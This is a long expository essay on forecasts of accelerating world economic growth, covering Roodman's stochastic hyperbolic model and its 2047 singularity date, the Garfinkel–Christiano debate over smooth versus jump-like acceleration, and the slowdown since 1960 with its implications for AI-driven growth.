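Economists usually forecast this century's growth from population projections and past growth in output per person. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year in 2019 to 0.7% by 2100. American output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, and countries that grew faster, such as Japan, slowed once they caught up. Together these facts suggest that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

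The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors used "inside view" for a forecast built from the details of a case and "outside view" for one based instead on how similar cases turned out. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it "1 day before deadline".

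Hanson had applied this idea to AI in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post that uses his growth modes as the comparison cases. Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the answer depends on which cases a forecaster picks. Hanson compared self-improving AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky would have compared it with the origin of life. Another writer grouped it with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had supposedly come true. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In the comments, Hanson answered that the outside and inside views lie on a continuum, from familiar surface features to long chains of reasoning about inner workings.

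Roodman used the world economy's past as his comparison class. He estimated how its growth rate has changed with its size, so he did not have to choose between farming and the origin of life as a precedent. But this is still a single history, with no economy larger than today's. He wanted to use the result to test the inside view, not to replace it.

### Shocks that carry forward

Von Foerster fitted a curve to his data and treated each point's distance from it as an error with no effect on later points. If one estimate is 10% below the curve, his method still predicts that the next will be on it. But a plague that destroys a tenth of output leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. On a hyperbola with a scale exponent B of 0.55, such a loss lengthens the time left until the singularity by 6%, or about 700 years if 12,000 years remain.

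Because early luck has such large effects, the range of possible outcomes becomes wide and lopsided, with a few histories racing far ahead of the rest. Roodman therefore put the shocks inside the growth process. In his model, the growth rate of output Y at each moment is

s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

The first term is the familiar hyperbolic one. The constant drift δ stands for gains or losses that don't depend on the size of the economy, such as machines wearing out or people forgetting skills. In full, the equation is

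dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)dW

where dW is a tiny step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. Without shocks or drift, Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, and the singularity comes when it reaches zero. With shocks, it fluctuates randomly as it falls, following an equation that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and that economists later used in finance. Roodman could use Feller's solutions to calculate the probability that output has reached infinity by any given year.

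The method also handles uneven gaps in the data. Roodman's first two output estimates are 5,000 years apart and his last two only nine. Kremer's regressions added one random error to the average growth rate in each period, whatever its length. But if shocks arrive every five years and each affects later growth, their combined effect over ten years is not the same as one ten-year error. Kremer's method is therefore inconsistent with itself, although he reduced the problem by giving longer periods more weight.

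Roodman simulated many histories with a true B of 0.552, then estimated B from each using both his method and Kremer's. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. His method was bound to do better because he had generated the histories from his own model, but the size of the difference shows how imprecise the older estimates may have been.

### Steady growth as a special case

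To see whether the curve he had fitted to past output had any basis in economics, Roodman started from the growth model Robert Solow published in the 1950s. In Solow's model, the economy reinvests part of its output in machines, and later versions add skills. The number of workers and the level of technology grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. These rates determine how fast output can grow in the long run, so the model gives steady growth because Solow assumed the rates were fixed.

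Roodman then made every input except land accumulable, as in his illustrative economy, where machines, workers and skills have exponents adding up to 0.9 and technology has an exponent of 1. Suppose output in that economy grows at a constant rate g and technology at a constant rate a. Two conditions must hold:

- Machines, workers and skills can grow steadily only if they keep pace with the output reinvested in them, so they also grow at g. Output growth is then g = a + 0.9g, which means a = 0.1g.
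- New technology each year is proportional to A^φ·Y, so its growth rate is proportional to A^(φ−1)·Y. This stays constant only if g = (1 − φ)·a.

Putting the first condition into the second gives 1 = 0.1 × (1 − φ), so steady growth requires φ to be exactly −9. Growth accelerates if φ is higher and fades if it is lower. Roodman's estimate from American data is about −3, well inside the accelerating range.

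An economy capable of accelerating growth can still fail to take off if it starts too small, because wear and tear outpaces reinvestment. In one of Roodman's simulations, technology, machines and skills each start at 0.03117 units, and the economy barely changes for a very long time before reaching a singularity around the year 1800. When they start a third of a percent lower, at 0.03107, the economy never escapes poverty.

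The calculation shows that steady growth needs a special explanation if all the inputs are accumulable. But population stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition. Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth keeps economic growth steady. Roodman replied that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. This is a problem for Jones's explanation, but it doesn't show that acceleration is about to resume. Roodman claimed only that steady growth might be a pause of a century or so.

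### A singularity in 2047

Roodman built his own series of gross world product, mainly from Maddison's income figures and the population atlas by McEvedy and Jones. He rejected De Long's adjustment for new goods, since goods had also improved before 1800. He also rejected De Long's method of inferring early incomes from population growth. Instead, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population between the dates that Maddison covers. As a result, income per person in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

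Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BC, well after the evolution of language, which let people spread ideas much faster. Starting then also avoids the least reliable figures. For example, Hanson's model used an estimate of half a million people for around 750,000 BC, but Roodman checked the source of that estimate and found that the area and population density given there imply 9.65 million.

For the years after 1950, he used one observation per decade, because yearly figures include short-lived booms and recessions that could hide the long-run trend. He also gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

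With these choices, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The growth rate therefore doubles whenever output becomes three and a half times as large. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach the singularity by 2047, and the probability that it never comes is about 10^−69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the singularity possible but not inevitable, but the randomness made almost no difference.

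The 95% margin of error on 2047 is 16 years either way, but it covers only the imprecision in estimating the median. Chance adds a separate spread. Even if the fitted numbers were exactly right, Roodman's formula implies that 95% of futures would reach the singularity between about 2038 and 2062. The figure of 10^−69 also assumes that the equation is correct, and the probability that it isn't must be far larger.

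Roodman repeated the calculation with other data:

| Data | B | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
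| Preferred series, early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 |

Roodman checked the early figures by dividing or multiplying them by up to 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, and the result hardly changed. But this check covers only errors that make the figures all too high or all too low. It would not cover the twelvefold disagreement over population in 4000 BC.

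The two series that end in 2000 cast more doubt on the forecast. With Roodman's data up to 2000, the singularity was 31 years away, in 2031. With data up to 2019, it was still 28 years away, in 2047. De Long's series put it in 2022, which has already passed.

When the model is fitted to population, B is about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03, and the singularity moves to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The model implies population growth of 1.2% a year in 2019, close to the actual 1.1%, so at least its starting point is realistic. B is almost the same for population as for output, as expected, because most early growth in output was growth in population.

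The model is a poor fit for output per person, which barely rose for thousands of years and then shot up. A single equation can match that rise only with a very large B. With B that large, the median path simulated from 10,000 BC reaches infinity by 6600 BC for both the world and France. The model has only one variable, so it cannot represent Malthus's mechanism.

When the output series is extended back a million years, with yearly data after 1950, the fitted model implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off, and only one of 99 simulated histories does. Roodman suggested that humanity may have been lucky, and that nobody would be around to study the unlucky histories. He also offered a more ordinary explanation, that the model leaves out too much.

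### Where history departs from the model

Actual output since 10,000 BC stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because Roodman fitted the model to the same data and the paths vary widely. In one set of twenty paths, one reaches infinity by 3000 BC and others still have not reached it by AD 5000.

A harder test is to predict each observation from earlier ones alone. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date, and output was again above the 90th percentile. The three results suggest that the industrial revolution broke from the earlier pattern of growth. Roodman also debated this question with the researcher Ben Garfinkel.

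By contrast, the four observations since 1990 are all low in their predicted ranges. When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series, each observation from 1960 onwards fell lower in its range than the one before. If the model were correct, these positions would be independent, but a statistical test rejects independence (p = 0.007).

The forecast for 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate well above the actual one. Putting output of $73.6 trillion into the fitted equation gives expected growth of about 7% a year in 2019. Actual growth was 2.9% that year and had averaged 3.7% since 2000. Without shocks, a hyperbola with this B takes 25 years to reach infinity from a starting rate of 7%, but 49 years from 3.7%. Changing only the starting rate to 3.7% would move the date to about 2068.

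The shocks are also too large for the modern economy. For the 2019 economy, the fitted equation gives a typical yearly shock of about 10% of output, but yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. Roodman warned that the model might misjudge the randomness, because B determines both how fast growth accelerates and how quickly the shocks increase.

One reader of Roodman's post on the Effective Altruism Forum called the work a useful technical repair to a "naive model" but said it offered no new insight into whether an explosion was coming. The reader pointed out that Kremer had already changed his own model to allow for families having fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but unlike Hanson's model and the earlier hyperbolas, Roodman's can measure how unusual the industrial revolution or the recent slowdown was, even though the results count against the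 model.

### Infinity and instability

Roodman gave three reasons why output could not really become infinite. The first is that the equation treats progress as infinitely many tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. In his simplest example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all its inputs, including technology, and output rises to 4. In the next generation it reinvests four times as much, so the inputs triple and output reaches 36. A third round would bring output to 1,764. Growth gets faster each round, but output is still finite after any finite number of rounds.

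Another simplification is that people in the model always reinvest the same shares of output, or shares that change by a fixed rule. Real people would save and spend differently if they saw the economy accelerating or their surroundings deteriorating.

The third reason is that production needs energy and materials, and the supply of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior is limited. Roodman added natural resources to his model that replenish by 0.1% a year but shrink as output grows. At first the slow build-up of resources brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then the growing economy uses them up, and output collapses to zero. Another forum reader was dismayed that hardly anyone had discussed this result. The simulation is only an illustration, since nobody in it conserves resources or finds substitutes, but it shows that growth can accelerate as it did in history without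 output becoming infinite.

Roodman concluded that the human economy is unstable, and that output could soar, crash, or do one and then the other. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another acceleration, and also a possible cause of collapse, along with pandemics, nuclear winter and environmental damage. His theory supports the claim of instability better than it supports the date of 2047, because an unstable economy can go a long time without exploding or collapsing, as his simulated one did before its takeoff.

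## Whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps

Roodman fitted a single equation to 12,000 years of growth. Three months later, in September 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the early records could support any such equation. His Effective Altruism Forum post, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), which links to a much longer document, reports very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. Christiano and Roodman, who had both commented on an earlier version, replied at length under the post.

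Garfinkel defined the hyperbolic growth hypothesis as the claim that, from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Taken strictly, this means a scale exponent B of 1. He leaned towards the alternative of a "phase transition", in which a barrier fell or a new feedback began around the industrial revolution, and a slow-growing economy became fast-growing within a few centuries. Both accounts predict rapid growth after 1800, but only the hyperbolic one predicts that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, so the early figures matter most for deciding between them.

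### Regressions on guesswork

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He still ran regressions on the figures, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one data point at a time. The estimate of B was not clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

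When he instead gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the series, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from zero until around the industrial revolution.

An interval of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes a B of 1, but it includes exponential growth and nearly reaches the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population. It therefore confirms neither the hyperbola nor the alternative. Garfinkel agreed that nobody should infer much from it either way, since he regarded many of the figures as little better than armchair guesses.

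Christiano thought it more informative to compare two long periods. In Kremer's figures, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. But if the population in the year 1 was 50% higher than in Kremer's figures, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.048%, and most of the acceleration disappears. Christiano thought the real error could easily be larger, and he provisionally accepted that the figures can't show whether growth sped up between the arrival of farming and about 1500.

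Estimates of B from the whole series can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, because any lasting increase in the growth rate produces a positive B. Garfinkel's example is a population that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows 2% a year. Its growth is never hyperbolic, but the regression finds a B well above zero because growth is zero when the population is small and 2% when it is larger. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the full series could in principle come from a single jump.

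Garfinkel also examined population curves that archaeologists had built from radiocarbon dates. Once they correct for deposits that have since disappeared, more charcoal and human remains from a period suggest more people. In many regions, the curves show population rising sharply within a few thousand years and then levelling off or falling. The archaeologists often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Over the millennia containing these surges, population grew about as fast as it did between the years 1 and 1500, by the usual estimates. This fits separate regional jumps better than a steady worldwide acceleration.

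Christiano doubted the explanation because people had usually farmed in these places earlier, and "intensive" farming seemed to begin wherever the curve turned upwards. He had also fitted curves to models of smooth acceleration with random shocks, and thought that individual runs looked much like the archaeologists' graphs. Garfinkel hadn't analysed the radiocarbon data statistically, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they were almost useless for deciding between the two accounts.

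### Exponents, errors and parameters

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. A hyperbola reaches infinity for any B above zero, so evidence against a B of 1 counts against a particular speed of acceleration but not against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed, and said that, given accurate data, he would call history consistent with the hypothesis only if B between 5000 BC and 1700 was not significantly below 0.5. His own interval, from a slightly longer series, ends at almost exactly 0.5.

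Roodman's other complaint was that people kept saying one model fitted better than another without saying what they meant by a good fit. Write output as

y = f(t) + e

where f is the proposed curve and e is the error left over. If the errors can take any form, every curve fits, including the Manhattan skyline. Statisticians therefore usually require the errors to be independent of one another. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, leaves errors that are all positive afterwards, and this pattern reveals that the curve is wrong. Kremer had checked his regressions for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed them too quickly.

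Roodman's tests on the years since 1960 had shown that his equation does badly by this standard, and he conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But he had seen no simple theory of episodes, meaning equations that derive the next change from the current state of the economy. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed 12,000 years ago. Garfinkel pointed to growth models that contain a phase change, such as one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough, though he wasn't convinced by any particular one.

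Christiano favored the smooth curve mainly because it has fewer parameters. A model with three exponentials needs a growth rate and a starting size for each, so it allows many possible histories. If a theory allows 100 equally likely histories and one of them matches the data, the match supports it only a hundredth as much as it would support a theory that allowed only that history. He added that three exponentials fit terribly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a real phase transition need not look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening.

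Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how far to trust historians. Christiano suspected that people take separate growth modes seriously only because of a folk belief in two abrupt revolutions. Garfinkel replied that the evidence for those revolutions includes much more than output estimates. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital, farmers depended on plants and animals for almost all their energy, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth until the modern era. Christiano thought a long list of causes made a jump less likely, since causes that vary independently produce gradual change. He is right about independent causes, but Garfinkel's view requires only that these causes changed within the same few centuries, and most economic historians believe they did.

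### When a fast sector overtakes the whole

Apparent jumps can also arise without any sudden change. Christiano suggested thinking of the food supply as foraged food plus farmed food. If farming grows at a steady rate while foraging stays flat, the total barely grows until farming makes up a large share of it, and then the total's growth rate rises quickly. He thought AI might produce the same effect through an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years.

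As in Hanson's model, growth of the whole is a weighted average of the growth of its parts, and here the weights are simply their shares of output. A sector that doubles every two years grows 41% a year. With the rest of the economy growing 3% a year, this gives:

| Automated share of output | World growth if the sector doubles every two years | World growth if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
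| 1% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 37.6% | 90.3% |

At the slower rate, the sector takes seven and a half years to grow from 1% to 10% of output, and another seven to reach 50%. The world growth rate rises more than sixfold in that time, although the sector's own growth rate never increases. At the faster rate, each step takes about three and a half years. A historian with one output estimate per century would record a jump, even though anyone following the sector would have expected the acceleration.

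Christiano did not expect this mechanism to cause a fast takeoff as he defined it. It can't do so in the table, because the fastest-growing part of the economy takes a full year to double, and the whole economy can't double any sooner.

The economic historian Anton Howes argued in the same discussion that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in the year 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Total output can therefore grow smoothly while parts of the economy change abruptly, or the reverse.

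### The industrial revolution against the trend

Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on a log-log graph of doubling time against the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution falls almost perfectly on this line, though the group calls its analysis very crude and takes no considered view. By Roodman's stricter test, output was surprisingly high from 1820 to 1913. Both results can hold because growth at twice the expected rate looks like a small deviation on a graph spanning several powers of ten. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) argues that the industrial revolution did not affect the path of world output at all, but it takes Maddison's estimates for early centuries at face value.

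The smooth account has more trouble explaining where the Industrial Revolution began. If more people produce more ideas, Britain was an unlikely place for it to start. Garfinkel noted that China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people, yet historians usually credit it with negligible technological progress in the same period. He also noted that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below what a country's size would allow, and perhaps every country had such barriers before 1800.

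Christiano was willing to attribute the difference between Britain and China to noise. In a model like Roodman's, random fluctuations around the time of the Industrial Revolution last about 500 years, so it would not have been surprising for China to industrialize a few centuries after Britain. He noted that China's population seemed to have more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and asked whether China was accelerating too.

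Garfinkel attributed that surge largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grow on land unsuited to rice or wheat. He cited estimates that Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 and that the industrial sector shrank by half. Christiano agreed that the surge sounded like a blip. The surge weakens the evidence for hyperbolic growth more than he allowed, because estimates of early growth rely on population, and here a chance transfer of crops sharply raised population while invention stagnated.

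### Scoring the two models

Ege Erdil argued for jumps in his 2022 essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, which won a prize in Metaculus' AI Progress Essay Contest. The essay counts how many times world output doubled in each phase of history. Using Hanson's figures, Erdil got 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and he put industry at about 10 so far.

He then assumed that each doubling carries the same unknown chance of ending the current phase, and started with no strong opinion about what that chance is. The probability that the industrial phase lasts at least x more doublings works out as

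(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far, and the power of 2 comes from the two transitions already observed. The formula gives a 14% chance of a new phase within two doublings, or about 40 years at recent growth rates, and a 50% chance within about 11 doublings. To raise 14% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it isn't. Erdil thought AI progress as of early 2022 was much weaker evidence than that.

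In the comments, a defender of smooth acceleration proposed a way to compare the two models without hindsight. The test would move through history a century at a time, fitting both models to the data available by then and using each to assign a probability to every possible growth rate over the next hundred years. Each model's score would be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to what actually happened, so extra parameters would help only if they improved the predictions. The commenter expected the hyperbola to score higher, having tried similar exercises in which a mixture of exponentials predicted the following century badly, but admitted that those attempts were limited because no supporter of jumps had written down a formal model to test.

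Erdil conceded that the hyperbolic model might score better overall, but he cared more about forecasting the chance that output will grow more than eightfold in the time it last took to double. A new growth phase would look like such a burst. He counted two in history and the commenter counted at most one, so any score on this forecast would depend mainly on each model's starting assumptions.

English data did shift Erdil's view. Output in England grew about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling every 115 years, whereas other farming societies took a thousand years or more to double theirs. Growth then rose to about 2% a year until the early twentieth century. England was therefore already growing unusually fast three centuries before the usual date of the industrial revolution, which suggests that growth accelerated gradually, at least there. Erdil had dated the start of the transition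 to the early 1600s, but he found the evidence less clear than he had thought.

### What each reading implies for the future

The two accounts are closer over the very long run than the debate between them suggests. In Hanson's fit, growth became 246 times faster after output had grown 480-fold under hunting, and 144 times faster after it had grown 190-fold under farming. A smooth curve through those steps would have a B of about 0.9 in both cases. The accounts differ in what they say happens between the steps, and so in what they predict next.

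If growth accelerates smoothly, faster growth is the default, and any long period without it needs an explanation. If growth accelerates in jumps, the present rate could last for centuries or give way to a much faster one with little warning. Erdil estimated that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance. For an economy that doubles every 20 years, that is less than a decade of warning, so ordinary growth today would be weak evidence about growth over the next 50 years.

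Jumps do not rule out a singularity either. Roodman observed that Hanson could have continued his series beyond the next mode. Suppose that mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for ten doublings, or 20 weeks. If each later mode is 150 times faster than the one before and also lasts for ten doublings, the first takes 22 hours and the second takes nine minutes. The durations add up to a finite total, so output would become infinite in finite time, as it does in hyperbolic growth, although physical limits would intervene long before then.

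The two patterns can also be combined. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, his other winning essay, Erdil used a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent to describe growth once AI can replace human researchers. He gave even odds that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one, Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

Growth has jumped twice, and Garfinkel thought this record alone should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, though it does not show when. Christiano summed up his own reading of history as "maybe, maybe not". He still considered that a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he had to judge the timing by looking at the technology.

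The answer mattered more to Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays cite accelerating growth as support for the claim that AI could transform the world before 2100. On his blog, Cold Takes, he called the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with that pattern. If better data showed separate growth modes instead, he would lose his projection of infinite output this century, but he thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable substitute. It also implies a dramatic acceleration this century, although growth might not reach its fundamental limits until early in the next.

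The theoretical part of his case would still hold, because it comes from economic models of what happens when machines can do both research and production. He would also keep his reply to people who demand extraordinary evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth, since growth has changed enormously before, whether smoothly or in jumps. He judged that his conclusions would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. One side of the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* also cites past accelerations, along with the double-digit growth of East Asian economies as they caught up with richer ones, only as a reason not to dismiss world growth of 20% a year before examining the arguments for it.

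## The end of accelerating growth around 1960 and what it means for AI forecasts

Whether world growth sped up smoothly or in jumps before the twentieth century, it has not sped up since the 1960s. Critics argue that explosive-growth forecasts fail because they assume growth will keep accelerating, even though it stopped accelerating about sixty years ago.

### What ended, and when

Population growth peaked first, at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, which uses United Nations estimates from 2024. The older figure was 2.1% in 1968. In 1963 the world had about 3.2 billion people, so it was adding roughly 73 million a year. StatisticsTimes gives an increase of 69 million for 2026, from a population more than two and a half times as large. The population has therefore risen in nearly a straight line, as the Union of Concerned Scientists'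 *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century* points out. A straight line corresponds to a scale exponent B of −1, because the growth rate halves each time the population doubles.

In 1963 the population was growing faster than von Foerster's doomsday formula predicted. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until its singularity, which gives 1.6% for 1963, 2.1% for 1980 and 3.7% for 2000. Actual growth had fallen below the predicted rate by 1980, and the gap then widened every year. This is why the formula's population figures looked accurate until the 1990s, although growth had stopped accelerating three decades earlier.

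World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022) gives averages of 3.4% for the 2000s and 3% for the 2010s, and its *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) projects 2.5% for the 2020s, which would be the slowest decade since the 1960s. The decline was not steady, as Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* finds that growth in the 1990s was only slightly faster than in the 2020s.

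The World Bank (2026) reports growth of 2.9% in 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised energy prices. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund's figures tend to be higher because it gives more weight to poorer countries, which grow faster.

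World output has doubled about three times since 1960. With Roodman's B of 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from 5% to about 16%. Instead, the growth rate fell by about half, which corresponds to a B of around −0.3.

World Bank forecasters hope for a recovery. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’* that in the Bank's well-managed scenario, AI, clean energy and regional trade would lift growth in the 2030s above the average of the 2000s. But growth could still be slower than in the 1960s.

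If output per person in the richest countries ever accelerated, it stopped doing so in the nineteenth century. In the United States it has grown very steadily since 1820, at about 1.7% a year. Growth was unusually fast in the 1960s, when the yearly figures in Statistics Times (2026) average 3.3% for 1961 to 1969, but it then returned to roughly its old rate. The date of 1960 therefore fits world population and world output, but not the countries that produce most new technology.

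Lower birth rates explain only part of the slowdown in world output growth. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell by a little under one percentage point, while output growth fell by more than two. Much of the rest came from the end of catch-up growth in countries such as Japan.

### Fewer births, more researchers

The demographic transition broke the link from output to population, one of the two links in Kremer's model. Births per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, while world output grew about eightfold. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, notes that a quarter of the world's people live in countries whose populations have already peaked.

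The link from people to ideas survived, and Charles Jones based a theory of steady growth on it. It uses the rule for new technology that Kremer borrowed from him, with the number of researchers, R, in place of the whole population. The growth rate of technology, A, is then

g = q·R·A^(φ−1)

If φ is below 1, growth slows as technology advances, unless the number of researchers rises to compensate. The two effects balance when

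g = (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the new technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which is set outside the model. With Roodman's estimate of φ = −3, the number of researchers must grow 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1% a year.

Jones's theory explains steady growth better than Roodman's model, in which φ had to be exactly −9. It produces steady growth with any φ below 1, because when technology grows unusually fast, new ideas become harder to find and growth slows again.

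Jones pointed out in 1995 that research effort had risen greatly without raising productivity growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two others, found the same pattern in individual technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

These measurements are rougher than they look. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) note that official research spending covers only a fraction of innovation and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing, so estimates of φ are unstable. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) Economists have also proposed other reasons for falling research productivity, such as each generation having to learn more before it can contribute, or barriers that stop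 knowledge from spreading between firms.

Semi-endogenous theory can answer Roodman's complaint that American population growth fell fourfold while growth in output per person hardly changed. The theory ties growth to the number of researchers, which rose faster than the population because a growing share of people went into research. But this explanation makes steady growth something of a coincidence, since the rising share had to offset slower population growth decade after decade, for no particular reason.

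The share of people in research also cannot rise forever. If φ is −3 and the number of researchers stopped growing, A⁴ would increase by the same amount each year. Technology that had been growing 1% a year would take 375 years to double instead of 70, and the next doubling would take another 6,000 years. On this theory, the steady growth of the last two centuries is temporary. As births fall, growth should fade unless something other than people can do research.

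A child born in 1963 could not have joined a laboratory until the 1980s, so a shortage of researchers caused by falling births cannot explain why growth in world output slowed in the 1970s. The demographic transition is a good explanation of why growth did not keep accelerating towards a singularity, but explaining why growth fell when it did also requires the end of catch-up growth.

### Turning money back into researchers

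Scott Alexander connected the demographic transition to the prospects for AI in a 2019 Slate Star Codex post, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. The post grew out of a conversation with Christiano, whom Alexander credits with most of the good ideas.

Alexander plotted the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale. Until about 1960, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. He wrote that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have extrapolated the line to within a century or two of the same date. This slightly overstates the agreement, since AI Impacts' fits to different periods gave dates ranging from 1700 to 2100.

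Choosing 2020 as the date of the singularity also makes the break look more dramatic. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the number of years left until the singularity. If the singularity was due in 2020, doubling times should have fallen to zero by then, but if it was due in 2100, they should have fallen by only 43% between 1960 and 2020. Doubling times rose over those years, so the trend broke whichever date is used. Alexander found a similar pattern when he used the size of the economy instead of the date.

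Christiano's explanation, like Kremer's, starts from the limit on how fast people can have children. He suggested that once technology was improving faster than any population could grow, extra output went into machines and higher incomes. On this view, growth after the Industrial Revolution made people richer rather than more numerous, while total output stayed on its old curve. Alexander presented this part as very speculative. In the British data, he saw a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850, after the plague years and before families became smaller.

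Machines could replace the missing people in the fields, but, as Alexander put it, "tractors can't invent things". A society that reinvests its output in tractors produces more food but not more ideas, so its growth continues but stops accelerating. Extra money once supported extra people, some of whom made discoveries. Now it can at best send a larger share of a stable population to college.

AI might let people turn money into researchers again. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that the AI would not have to be much smarter than a person. Hyperbolic growth could resume as long as a richer world could get more research done by buying more computing power. He expected another bottleneck to stop it eventually, but thought "things could get very strange" before then.

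One reader replied that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but thought this would not be enough to restore hyperbolic growth. If one AI system doubles a researcher's output, adding a second does not raise it to three times the original level, so the number of people still limits the amount of research, however much money is available.

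### How much the slowdown counts against each forecast

The objection's first premise, that the acceleration stopped, is sound. Roodman suggested that steady growth might be a temporary deviation lasting a century or so. Doublings of output are a better measure of its length than years, because under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last. Although sixty years seems short next to 12,000, output has doubled about three times since 1960, as many times as it did in De Long's figures between about 600 BC and 1715, before the Industrial Revolution.

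The second premise, that the forecasts assume continued acceleration, is true of extrapolations such as Roodman's. For 2019, his fitted curve implied more than twice the actual growth rate, and each further decade of ordinary growth moves his forecast date later.

Hanson's growth modes imply steady growth until the next mode arrives, so a long period without acceleration does not count against them. The fall in the growth rate fits his account less well, because his preferred formula had growth rising towards 12% a year.

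Other forecasts rest on a mechanism, predicting that growth accelerates whenever people can reinvest output in whatever produces ideas. On this theory, acceleration ended around 1960 because such reinvestment was no longer possible. It would become possible again if AI could do the work of researchers, a case Tom Davidson developed in 2021, but whether AI will do so is an open question.

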